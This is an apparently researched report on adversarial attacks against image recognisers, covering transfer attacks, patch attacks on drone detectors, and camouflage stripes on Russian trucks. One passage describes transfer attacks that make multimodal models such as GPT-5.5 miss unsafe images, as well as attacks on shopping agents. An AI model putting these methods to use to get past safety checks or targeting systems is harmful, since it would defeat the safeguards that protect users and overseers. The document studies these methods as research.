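An attacker who can neither open the recogniser nor query it can still build a different model, compute a perturbation on that one and hope that it also fools the real one. This is a transfer attack. The attacker's own model is the substitute, and the real recogniser is the target. A navy that wanted its frigates to pass as cruise ships would go through four steps:

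1. Gather images. The navy can photograph its own ships and download pictures of civilian ones.
2. Obtain a substitute, either by downloading a public network or by training one on the images.
3. Compute the perturbation. The navy has the substitute's weights, so it can use any white-box method.
4. Use the perturbation against the target. The navy sees none of the target's answers, so it can't correct a perturbation that fails.

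The attacker carries out the first three steps on their own computers, where the defender can't monitor them. According to Suya and colleagues, the success of the fourth step depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are and how well the perturbation generalises beyond the substitute.

### Why a perturbation can carry over

In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, the attacker now has the substitute's weights v_i instead of the target's weights w_i. Moving each pixel against the sign of v_i lowers the target's score by

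ε Σ_i w_i · sign(v_i)

Changing a pixel helps the attack if the substitute's weight for that pixel has the same sign as the target's, and hurts it otherwise. About 66% of the signs must match to flip the label, so the attack can still work when the substitute has the wrong sign for about a third of the pixels.

Two separately trained networks may agree this often because they learn the same faint but useful patterns, as the mislabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, give the related explanation that two models that learn the same images well will represent them in similar ways, even if their weights differ. They add that this similarity weakens when the models' label lists overlap only partly, even if the models share an architecture. For example, a network that only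 separates frigates from cruise ships might need only hull colour. One that must also recognise corvettes, ferries and tankers needs other clues, so a perturbation that disrupts the colour clue may not affect it.

### How attackers avoid overfitting the substitute

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under the same rules. In most tests, they computed perturbations for 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and then tried them on other networks. The table gives the fooling rates for six attacks, counting any wrong label as a success. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another.

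| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| DIM, with varied inputs | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BFA, with a feature-level loss | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| OPS, with many varied inputs | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

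I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start. With ten steps, it fooled the substitute almost every time, but it fooled every other standard network less often than a single-step attack did. The extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Researchers call this overfitting, and most improvements to transfer attacks are ways of avoiding it.

Momentum adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one, so a direction has little influence unless it persists across steps. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, which favours changes that still work when the image looks slightly different. OPS combines many transformations with random changes to the image.

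A feature-level loss targets the network's middle layers instead of its final scores. The last layers are specific to how that network chooses between labels, while earlier ones respond to shapes and textures that other networks are more likely to use too. BFA tries to suppress the features peculiar to the substitute and strengthen the shared ones. Results depend heavily on which features are chosen: FIA, an older feature-level attack, reached 40.2% on Inception v3 and 12.6% on ViT, about the same as momentum alone.

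Attackers can also compute one perturbation on an ensemble of several substitutes. Suppose each substitute in the linear example agrees with the target on only 60% of the signs, which is too few to flip the label. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three substitutes gets 65% right and a vote of five gets 68%, which is enough. Real substitutes share many errors, especially if they were trained on the same images, so their variety matters as much as their number. In the benchmark, replacing ResNet-50 with an ensemble of four convolutional networks raised the fooling rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on another transformer, Swin.

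In experiments with 36 networks, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that models trained to resist attacks make better substitutes. A likely reason is that such a model relies less on fragile details that only it uses, so its gradient points to features that other models also use. A developer who publishes such a model may therefore help others attack someone else's. Awad and colleagues suggest that robustness tests should also measure how well a model's perturbations transfer to other models.

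Making a classifier give a specific wrong label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. One attack in the benchmark, SU, produced the chosen label every time on ResNet-50, but only 2.8% of the time on Inception v3 and 0.9% on ViT. L2T, the method with the highest average success rate, reached 79.4% on Inception v3 and 41.5% on ViT, but only 0.2% on a network trained on attacked images.

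Some of the benchmark's other figures should be interpreted with caution. The same hardened network had a fooling rate of 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, although MI-FGSM transfers far better elsewhere. Because the two rates are so close, they probably consist mainly of mistakes the network makes without any attack. Wang and colleagues also found that several attacks did worse than an older method, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Many of the best attacks compute several gradients at each step, so they take longer. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks by running time instead of by the number of steps.

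### Transfer to multimodal models

Transfer attacks also work on multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer in words. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, as substitutes. The attack alters a source picture until the substitutes represent it much like a different, target picture and its caption. The researchers then gave the altered picture to 24 models, none of which they had queried while computing it.

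At a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. An earlier method, M-Attack, averaged 36.2% with the same three substitutes. Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to aiming at several late layers at once, whereas earlier attacks on these models had mostly used only the last layer. They had compared how different networks arrange the same 1,000 pictures and captions, and found that some layers just before the last resembled the target models' layers more closely than the last one did.

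The average success rate on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. These rates also depend on how success was defined. The researchers had each target model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.8, at which its own attack succeeded on 17.7% of images against GPT-5.4 and 25.5% against Gemini 3.1. M-Attack, which appears in both studies, had a success rate on GPT-5.4 of 29.1% at the lower threshold and 2.1% at the higher one. The two studies did not run identical tests, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

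A vaguely wrong description can be enough to cause harm. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures and asked models whether they were unsafe. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the originals as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered versions. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. In another test on GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

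Other experiments show how much the choice of substitute matters. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 13% or 16% of the time with a single substitute, 41% with two, and 45% with four. In a preliminary test on known image encoders, the parts of such models that turn pictures into numbers, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but between 39% and 52% on three others. Newer models may also be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which used an older public model as its substitute, found small GPT-5 models more robust than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

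These results show that an attacker can fool a large proprietary model without knowing its weights or architecture, or seeing its outputs. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could fool a recogniser trained on infrared video from a military camera, because any public network used as a substitute is likely to resemble it less closely.

### Copying the target through its answers

An attacker who can query the target can build a better substitute by sending it many images, recording its outputs and training a new network to reproduce them. The substitute doesn't need the target's architecture or weights, as long as small changes to an image affect its output in a similar way.

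Copying also helps because the navy's categories for its photographs may not match the target's. A substitute trained on the target's answers learns the target's categories and some of its mistakes. An attacker with few suitable photographs can use artificial images instead, and Suya and colleagues list four attacks that do this using only the target's top label.

The main advantage is that once the copy is trained, the attacker can compute as many perturbations as needed without querying the target again. Suppose training a good copy takes 50,000 queries, while a label-only search takes 1,000 for each image. The copy then requires fewer queries overall if the attacker needs to perturb more than 50 images, which is less than two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The training queries can also be ordinary, varied pictures, so a monitor that checks for long runs of nearly identical images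 may not detect them.

Hybrid attacks use both a substitute and queries. In one type, the substitute guides the search, as in the label-only search by Ma and colleagues, which follows gradients from substitutes. If the substitute matches the target on 60% of the signs in the linear example, its perturbation cuts the score from 2 to about 0.75, and the label stays "military". A query attack that starts from this perturbation has to correct about 600 more signs to change the label, compared with about 1,600 if it starts from random guesses.

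In the other type, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the substitutes, for example by retraining them or by giving more weight to the ensemble members that best match the target. When Suya and colleagues added a substitute to an older, weaker query attack, the results contradicted a published claim that a newer method was better.

Someone with a captured drone could train a copy of its image classifier on the classifier's outputs and use the copy to attack other drones running the same software.

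### RAND's graded test

Most studies compare full knowledge with none, so they can't show which missing fact weakens an attack most. Zhang and colleagues tested levels of knowledge in between. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it labelled 73% of unaltered photographs correctly. They attacked it with FGSM, the one-step method, on 10,000 images left out of its training. The attacker could change every pixel. An attacker without the weights trained a substitute, and an attacker who didn't know the architecture had to use a wrong one.

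| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

The target's accuracy under attack was only 2 points higher when the attacker lacked the weights than when the attacker had full knowledge. It was 8 points higher when the attacker lacked both the weights and the architecture, and 7 points higher when the attacker lacked the weights and the training data. An attacker with none of the three still did 85% of the damage that full knowledge allowed. When Zhang and colleagues heavily blurred this attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor or resolution, the target's accuracy rose from 18% to 20%.

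The two middle cases differ by only one point, which is too small a gap to show that knowing the architecture helps an attacker more than knowing the data. Each result is a single figure, and the random start of training alone can make two networks differ.

The test probably also understates the value of the weights. FGSM is a weak white-box attack that transfers comparatively well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it fooled VGG-16 more often than the ResNet-50 for which it was computed, while a ten-step attack gave the attacker with the weights a lead of 63 points. In RAND's test, full knowledge had already reduced accuracy to 8%, so even a perfect white-box attack would have widened the gap between full and no knowledge only from 10 points to 18. A smaller budget might have separated the cases more clearly.

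The attacker's error about the architecture was also fairly small. The study describes the target as having 64 hidden layers and the substitute as having 32, but one of its notes calls the target a simple three-layer network, so the numbers may refer to the width of the layers instead. Either way, the attacker used a smaller network of the same general kind, which is a much milder error than using a convolutional network as the substitute for a transformer.

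The attacker with "none of these" still knew a good deal. The substitute had the same ten labels as the target and was trained on very similar images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker could train a model much like the target. In Suya and colleagues' terms, this looks like complete data overlap, even though the attacker didn't have the actual training images.

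Zhang and colleagues conclude that revealing a model's details gives an opponent a small advantage, but they expect the size of the advantage to vary from case to case. They advise the Pentagon to repeat the test on the models it uses.

### The Norwegian frigate study

A test on images of warships produced far less transfer. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020), a study led by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, simulated paint patterns that make frigates look civilian to a classifier. It used greyscale photographs from a ship-spotting website and did not test the patterns on real ships.

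The researchers trained classifiers of the ResNet family on two sets of images, a narrow one of 1,800 frigates and 1,800 cruise ships and a broad one of 25,000 military and 68,000 civilian ships of many types. Each classifier had to make no more than three errors on 191 test pictures. The researchers then trained a second network, a generator, to produce a pattern that would make one classifier label frigates as civilian. The pattern covered only a marked part of each ship. As a check, they filled the same area with a chessboard pattern or pieces of cruise ship photographs, and the classifiers still confidently recognised the frigates as military.

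The researchers made one pattern using a ResNet-18 trained on the narrow set and tested it on six frigate pictures:

| Classifier | Narrow set (frigate or cruise ship) | Broad set (military or civilian) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fooled on 5 of 6; the pattern's own model | Fooled on none |
| ResNet-34 | Fooled on 1 of 6 | Fooled on none |
| ResNet-50 | Less reliable | Fooled on none |

Knowing the architecture did not help when the data were different. The broad ResNet-18 had the same design as the model used to make the pattern, but the pattern did not even lower its confidence.

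Transfer worked slightly better in the opposite direction. A pattern made with the broad ResNet-18 easily fooled that model, and it fooled the narrow ResNet-18 on one of six pictures. Løkken and colleagues think this is because the broad training set includes the kinds of ship in the narrow set, while the narrow set contains only frigates and cruise ships. However, the broad pattern affected the narrow ResNet-50 more than the broad ResNet-50, even though the broad ResNet-50 was trained on the same data as the model used to make the pattern. They call their findings somewhat inconclusive.

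Six pictures are enough to support only some of these comparisons. If two classifiers were equally easy to fool and failed five times in total, the chance that all five failures would fall on the same classifier would be about 1.5%. The pattern therefore probably does work less well on the broad models than on its own model. But a pattern that fooled a classifier on 39% of all frigate pictures would still have about a 5% chance of fooling it on none of these six, so zero failures does not rule out transfer. The difference between one failure and none is too small to interpret.

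The researchers also made a pattern using four narrow classifiers of different depths, aiming to make all four less confident rather than to fool one completely. Each classifier labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but at least one as military. This shows that one pattern can affect several known models, but not that using an ensemble helps against an unknown model, because the researchers tested the pattern only on the four models used to make it.

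### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference is probably how much the attacker's data and labels overlapped with the target's. RAND's least informed attacker had similar pictures and the same ten categories as the target. The narrow frigate classifier was trained on a different task from the broad ones, with far fewer types of ship. The blurring test did not reproduce this mismatch, because blurred pictures of cats and trucks still belong to the same ten classes.

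The attackers also faced different limits. RAND's attacker could alter the whole image and compute a new change for each image. The Norwegian pattern could be much stronger within its area, but the same pattern had to work on many different frigates, and it left the rest of each ship visible. A classifier that relied on guns or radar masts outside the marked area would still detect them.

Resolution may also matter, but it could either help or hinder the attacker. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, while the published ship pictures are about 1,000 pixels wide. With more pixels, an attacker can add up more small effects. But more pixels also show more detail, so two networks have more ways to tell the same ships apart and may agree less.

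The targets were not equally strong either. RAND's network got 27% of unaltered photographs wrong, and an attack on it counted as a success if it produced any of nine wrong labels. The ship classifiers made almost no errors on their test pictures and had only one possible wrong label, so an attack had to switch a confident answer to the other label.

The two studies are therefore compatible. RAND's figures are closer to what an attacker can expect when the substitute is very similar to the target, and the frigate results show that this advantage can quickly disappear when the target has learned a different task. Neither study isolates how much a single missing fact weakens an attack on a military recogniser.

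### Closer to the military case

No published test appears to repeat RAND's graded comparison on overhead or military images. The TNO vehicle experiment changed the weights and the camera together, so it cannot separate their effects. Two studies from 2025 each examine one of the missing facts more closely.

Jalwana and colleagues found that most published transfer attacks were less "black-box" than they seemed, because the substitute and the target shared training images and labels. To avoid this overlap, they collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained substitutes on parts of that collection. The targets were standard networks with 1,000 ImageNet labels. The six classes in the attack tests included tanks, trailer trucks and military uniforms.

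With substitutes that knew only two classes, such as "tank" and "not a tank", the targets' accuracy fell by between 10.7% and 20.5% on average, depending on how the researchers generated the perturbations. The drop was much smaller than the 55 points in RAND's test, but the attacks and networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data and labels lead researchers to overestimate transfer. Their own test may still overstate the attacker's success, because ImageNet's pictures also came from the internet. An army's photographs of its own trucks may differ much more from the images that an opponent's drones record.

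*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows only which public network the developers started from. Developers of overhead-image classifiers often download a network trained on everyday photographs and retrain only its last one or two layers. The attacker searches for a perturbation that strongly activates selected neurons in the public network, using no information about the finished classifier's labels, training images or retraining. Because the finished classifier keeps some of the public weights, the false activations can carry over to it.

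The strongest version of the attack lowered the accuracy of unseen classifiers by 48% on UCM and 60% on AID, two public collections of overhead images. One fact, which a developer might mention in a conference paper, made up for almost everything else the attacker didn't know. The result applies to classifiers built from public weights and does not show how well the attack would work against one trained from scratch.

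Research on overhead images is moving towards attackers with less access. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Xu and Ghamisi with the first universal adversarial examples in this field, which exploit weaknesses that several models share. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which lists military reconnaissance among the uses of overhead images, argues that existing attacks make too little use of these images' distinctive features. If that is right, current transfer rates may understate what a specialised attack could achieve.

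## Altering the object instead of the image file

The TNO researchers added their pattern to the video digitally, which a truck crew cannot do. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker outside the opponent's network has to change the scene that the opponent's camera records, with paint, stickers or other coverings. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the same RAND experiment, notes that an attacker might still alter the images in transit if one organisation collects them and sends them to another for analysis.

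### What the camera removes

An attacker who edits the image file can set a pixel to a brightness of 137 and count on the model receiving 137. A pattern on a truck roof has to be printed, then filmed in sunlight through air and a lens, and the footage is usually compressed before it reaches the model. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Glare washes colours out, and shade darkens them. From a low angle, a flat pattern shrinks to a thin strip. Movement blurs it, and compression discards some of the fine detail.

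Distance has a similar effect, because each pixel covers more of the object. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives the example of a two-metre pattern made of 256 by 256 coloured cells. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, the pattern is only 36 pixels wide in the image. The model then receives about 1,300 pixels, each an average of roughly 50 of the pattern's 65,000 or so printed cells.

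Shrestha and colleagues built such limits into the search for a pattern and tested the resulting patterns on simulated aerial images. Their attacker had the weights of RetinaNet, a detector, and SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. The table gives the success rate against SegFormer-B0 when the camera was almost directly overhead.

| Altitude | Success rate |
|---|---|
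| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all altitudes, the rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day mattered less, with rates between 11% and 17%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only three vehicles. The attacker had the same complete knowledge of the model at every altitude, but knowing the weights could not restore detail that the camera had not recorded.

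The printer's limits had a less predictable effect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce. Restricting the pattern to those colours made it more effective against three of six ordinary segmentation models and less effective against two of four detectors.

### Patches computed over many views

A change of a few brightness steps is unlikely to survive all this, so physical attackers usually make visible changes instead. An adversarial patch changes a small part of the scene as strongly as the attacker likes. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, a faint attack changes every pixel by 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pixels start at mid-grey, a patch can change each one it covers by 0.5, and then needs to cover only about 200 pixels, or 2% of the image, to flip the label.

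Some researchers try to make the patch look ordinary. Shrestha and colleagues cite one aerial patch designed to resemble rust. Disguising the patch further restricts the search for one that works, and may be unnecessary if no person will look at the image.

A patch must also work in views that the attacker cannot predict exactly. The usual method is Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

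the average of L( f( t(x, p) ), y ) over many images x and transformations t

where f is the model, L is its loss and y is the right answer. Each transformation t places the patch in the image and imitates one possible view, for example by enlarging, rotating or darkening it. At each step, the attacker draws some random views, computes the gradient for each and adjusts the patch in the direction that helps most on average.

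Suppose a patch has to lower a vehicle's score by more than 2, and the camera may be at any of four distances. One pattern lowers the score by 7 at the first distance and has no effect at the others, an average of 1.75. A second pattern lowers it by 3 at all four. A search that tests only the first distance would choose the first pattern, which fails at the other three, while a search over all four would choose the second, which works at each of them.

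The best-known result of this method is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. The attacker still needs a model to supply the gradients, either the target or a substitute. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the camera, because a patch that works across the simulated views may fail at other distances or angles.

### RAND's test with a Jeep

RAND researchers hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the California desert. They recorded 22 videos, with and without patches, at heights from 0 to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Bright sun caused glare, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

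The researchers used three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained further on a different public or in-house collection: satellite images, aircraft images of cars, and drone images of a Humvee. The attacker had each detector's weights and the images used for this further training. They first added the patches digitally to test images from the same collections. The table gives the mAP for the larger of two patch sizes, with a random pattern of the same size for comparison.

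| Detector trained on | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft images of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues report that detection rates fell to nearly zero, but according to a note, "detection rate" here means mAP. On the Humvee images, recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still drew boxes round most of the Humvees. The mAP collapsed mainly because the detector also drew many false boxes. Recall includes low-confidence boxes, so a reporting threshold might have removed some of the correct ones. The satellite detector barely worked even without a patch. Only the car detector clearly went from finding vehicles to missing them, with recall falling from 0.62 to 0.01.

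The researchers then printed patches up to four feet square and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches disturbed the detectors only at low altitude. In their example from 100 feet, the detector marked the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

Hartnett and colleagues judged the same footage more harshly and could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The patches were meant to create false detections on themselves and suppress real ones nearby, so a badly placed box on the Jeep would not count as success. Up to the 100-foot limit, the patches therefore confused the detector about the Jeep's outline but did not hide the Jeep.

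Several checks point to scale as the likely cause. Patches added digitally to the desert footage worked, and close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections. But when the researchers resized either the patch or the background of a test image to 89.5%, the digital patch stopped working too.

The printed patches were much further from their intended scale. At the resolution of the satellite images, a patch 160 pixels wide would cover 48 metres of ground, about 40 times the width of the printed version. If each pixel of the drone video covered 10 centimetres, the printed patch would be 12 pixels wide. The researchers used Expectation over Transformation for just one patch, and they simulated sizes from half to double the original, which is far too narrow a range to cover this difference.

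The result is good evidence that a patch computed without regard to the camera will fail, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. It is weaker evidence that a patch will fail when the attacker knows the camera's resolution and approximate height and computes the patch to suit them. Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that even an attacker with far greater resources could not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions. They note that they tested only a few settings and judged some results by eye.

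Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They were considering reconnaissance aircraft at heights such as 25,000 feet. A small attack drone flies much lower and ends its flight next to the target, so its camera would eventually resolve a pattern on a truck, but the drone may already have locked on by then.

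### Newer tests from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got results more favourable to the attacker. They had full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images of cars, and they varied the patches' size, rotation and brightness during the search. They printed the patches, put them on or around three real cars, and filmed the cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's 100 feet (about 30 metres).

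The printed patches lowered the detector's average objectness score to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. Roof patches lowered it to 20–34% at the lower height and 21–75% at the greater one. The roof patches were smaller than RAND's largest, so size does not explain their better results. A closer match between the simulated and real views probably helped, but the cameras and detectors also differed.

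Woo and Lee do not say how often the detector missed a car. If its normal score were 0.9 and the reporting threshold 0.5, a fall to 20% of normal would hide the car, but a fall to 75% would not. They also do not report a printed random pattern for comparison. That comparison matters because, in their digital tests, a random patch on the roof cut the mAP from 56% to 20%, while the computed patch in the same place cut it to 6%. By this measure, covering the roof with a random pattern had about 70% of the computed patch's effect.

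Patches placed around the car reduced its score most in the digital test, but the printed versions were less effective than the roof patches. Small errors in position change how the surrounding patches line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

The study also concludes that simulating rain, fog and other weather during the search does not improve the attack, but this depends on the measure. Patches made with simulated weather reduced the average objectness score less than those made without it, but they resulted in a lower mAP in all six digital comparisons, so an attacker who wanted to degrade the final detections would have preferred them.

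Shrestha and colleagues tried a printed pattern too, on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed 24 pairs of images, with and without the pattern, and scaled the camera distance to imitate a real flight. In the 21 pairs within the simulated range of altitudes, the pattern never succeeded. With no successes in 21 independent trials, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

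1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

The simulated rate for near-overhead views was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the attack. The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses. If pictures of the same pose tend to give the same result, the test had closer to seven independent trials, and the limit rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues say the result is not evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

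Their simulations give another reason to doubt raw success rates. Against four detectors, the computed pattern succeeded in 3–7% of cases, but a plain decal of the same size succeeded in 1–5%. The pattern never beat the decal by more than 2.6 percentage points, even on RetinaNet, whose weights the attacker had.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that video would defeat even a very good patch. Suppose the patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. The detector then finds it in one frame out of 100, and at 30 frames per second,

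100 / 30 = 3.3 seconds

pass between detections on average. They consider this often enough for clever software to track the vehicle. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres per hour would cover 50 metres between detections.

The 99% is hypothetical, since no printed patch in the study's test came near it. A note in the study states that the argument also assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If so, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for ten seconds (300 frames) is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

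At 30 frames per second, the height, angle and light usually change very little from one frame to the next. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a patch's success depended heavily on height and angle, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

If instead the result stays the same for two seconds at a time, and the patch fails in one two-second block out of 100, it still hides the vehicle in 99% of frames. But the failures now come 200 seconds apart on average, and the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99^5, or about 95%. The 3.3-second figure is still correct as a long-run average, but it is little help in predicting how long the defender will have to wait.

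Correlated errors can also help the defender. A single detection lasting a thirtieth of a second looks like a false alarm, so tracking software may require several in a row. If errors were independent, three detections in a row would occur only about once every nine hours. In the two-second example, each failure lasts 60 consecutive frames, enough to establish a track. A drone that descends or circles also changes its view of the patch, and may reach an angle from which the patch fails continuously.

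RAND's argument is therefore strongest for a camera that watches a vehicle for a long time from changing positions, and much weaker for a drone that passes once and has a few seconds to pick a target. Testing it properly would require frame-by-frame results for whole flights, since an average success rate does not show how the failures are grouped.

### Cameras whose model is unknown

Two civilian demonstrations in 2026 involved cameras whose software the attacker did not control. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a test at the Def Con security conference in August. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist, helped cover a Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drive it past a camera made by Flock, which sells licence plate readers. "We proved it was effective," he said, but the report gives no success rate and mentions no comparison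 with an ordinary pattern.

Swearingen had developed his patterns by testing them on 11 open-source detection algorithms, changing a pattern whenever the software still recognised the object. He said some of these algorithms are used in systems associated with Flock. The attack was therefore closer to a transfer attack with a well-chosen substitute model than to an attack on a completely unknown model.

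The artist Simon Weckert made a shirt to confuse object-recognition cameras after Berlin police installed some outside a subway station. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, tried the shirt with Weckert's own camera and saw the label "PERSON" disappear whenever he held the shirt in front of himself. But the camera ran YOLO, which Weckert had used to develop the pattern. The police have not said which model they use, so Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on their cameras. He expects to need a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

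Both demonstrations used much shorter distances than the aerial tests, and neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a printed pattern would fool an unknown model.

### Stripes that need no model

Pictures of Russian trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to appear online in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with at least two designs, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. A Russian military blogger described it as "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

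Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone used a model to compute the stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. If those images show mostly dark green trucks, the classifier may have learned to rely on that colour, and nothing in its training determines how it will respond to stripes.

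A computed patch exploits how a particular model responds to its input, so the attacker needs the weights, the model's outputs or a good substitute model. For the stripes, the attacker needs only a reasonable guess about what the training images did not contain. A crew can apply them with ordinary paint, and they are large enough to remain visible at much greater distances and through much more blur than a finely detailed patch. But the crew cannot calculate whether the stripes will cause an error, or which one.

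Patterns that were not computed to fool a model varied widely in their effect. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random roof patch cut the detector's mAP by more than half, while RAND's random patch had no effect on the Humvee detector. In the Norwegian frigate study, the classifiers still confidently recognised warships partly covered by a chessboard pattern. None of these tests used a whole truck painted in stripes.

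Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that developers deliberately keep military target lists narrow. A model trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. Keeping the list narrow could also make the model more likely to miss a military truck in unfamiliar paint.

Humphreys expects any one design to work only until the defender has retrained the model on thousands of pictures of it, after which the crews can change the paint. RFE/RL reported that the swirling design might already be such a change. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but gave no details.

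The stripes also make a truck much easier for a person to notice, and Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike. Newdick adds that a drone could learn to detect the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. The stripes may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, and hiding from radar takes other means, such as reflectors. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, also names thermal cameras and the quality of the sensors and algorithms as deciding factors.

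None of these reports gives a success rate. A useful figure would compare losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and would count drones that selected targets automatically separately from drones whose operators chose the target. Without that comparison, the spread of the paint shows only that some Russian units thought it worth trying.

Russia used a similar method in 2023, when it laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that such tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Newdick's publication had suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the scene with a stored image. Such a missile may fail to find its target if the aircraft no longer matches the image. Stripes would not protect a truck in the same way from a drone that stores its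 target's image in flight, because that image would already include the stripes.

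## Attacks on radar image recognition

Radar responds to an object's shape and material rather than its colour, so stripes that confuse a camera have no effect on it. To mislead a radar recogniser, an attacker has to alter either the finished image file or the echoes the radar uses to build the image.

### How radar builds an image

A radar finds the distance to an object by timing the echo. A pulse takes 30 microseconds to reach an object 4,500 metres away and return, and the echo from a point 30 centimetres further off arrives two billionths of a second later. To separate echoes that close together, a synthetic aperture radar sweeps each pulse across a range of frequencies. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is

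c / 2B

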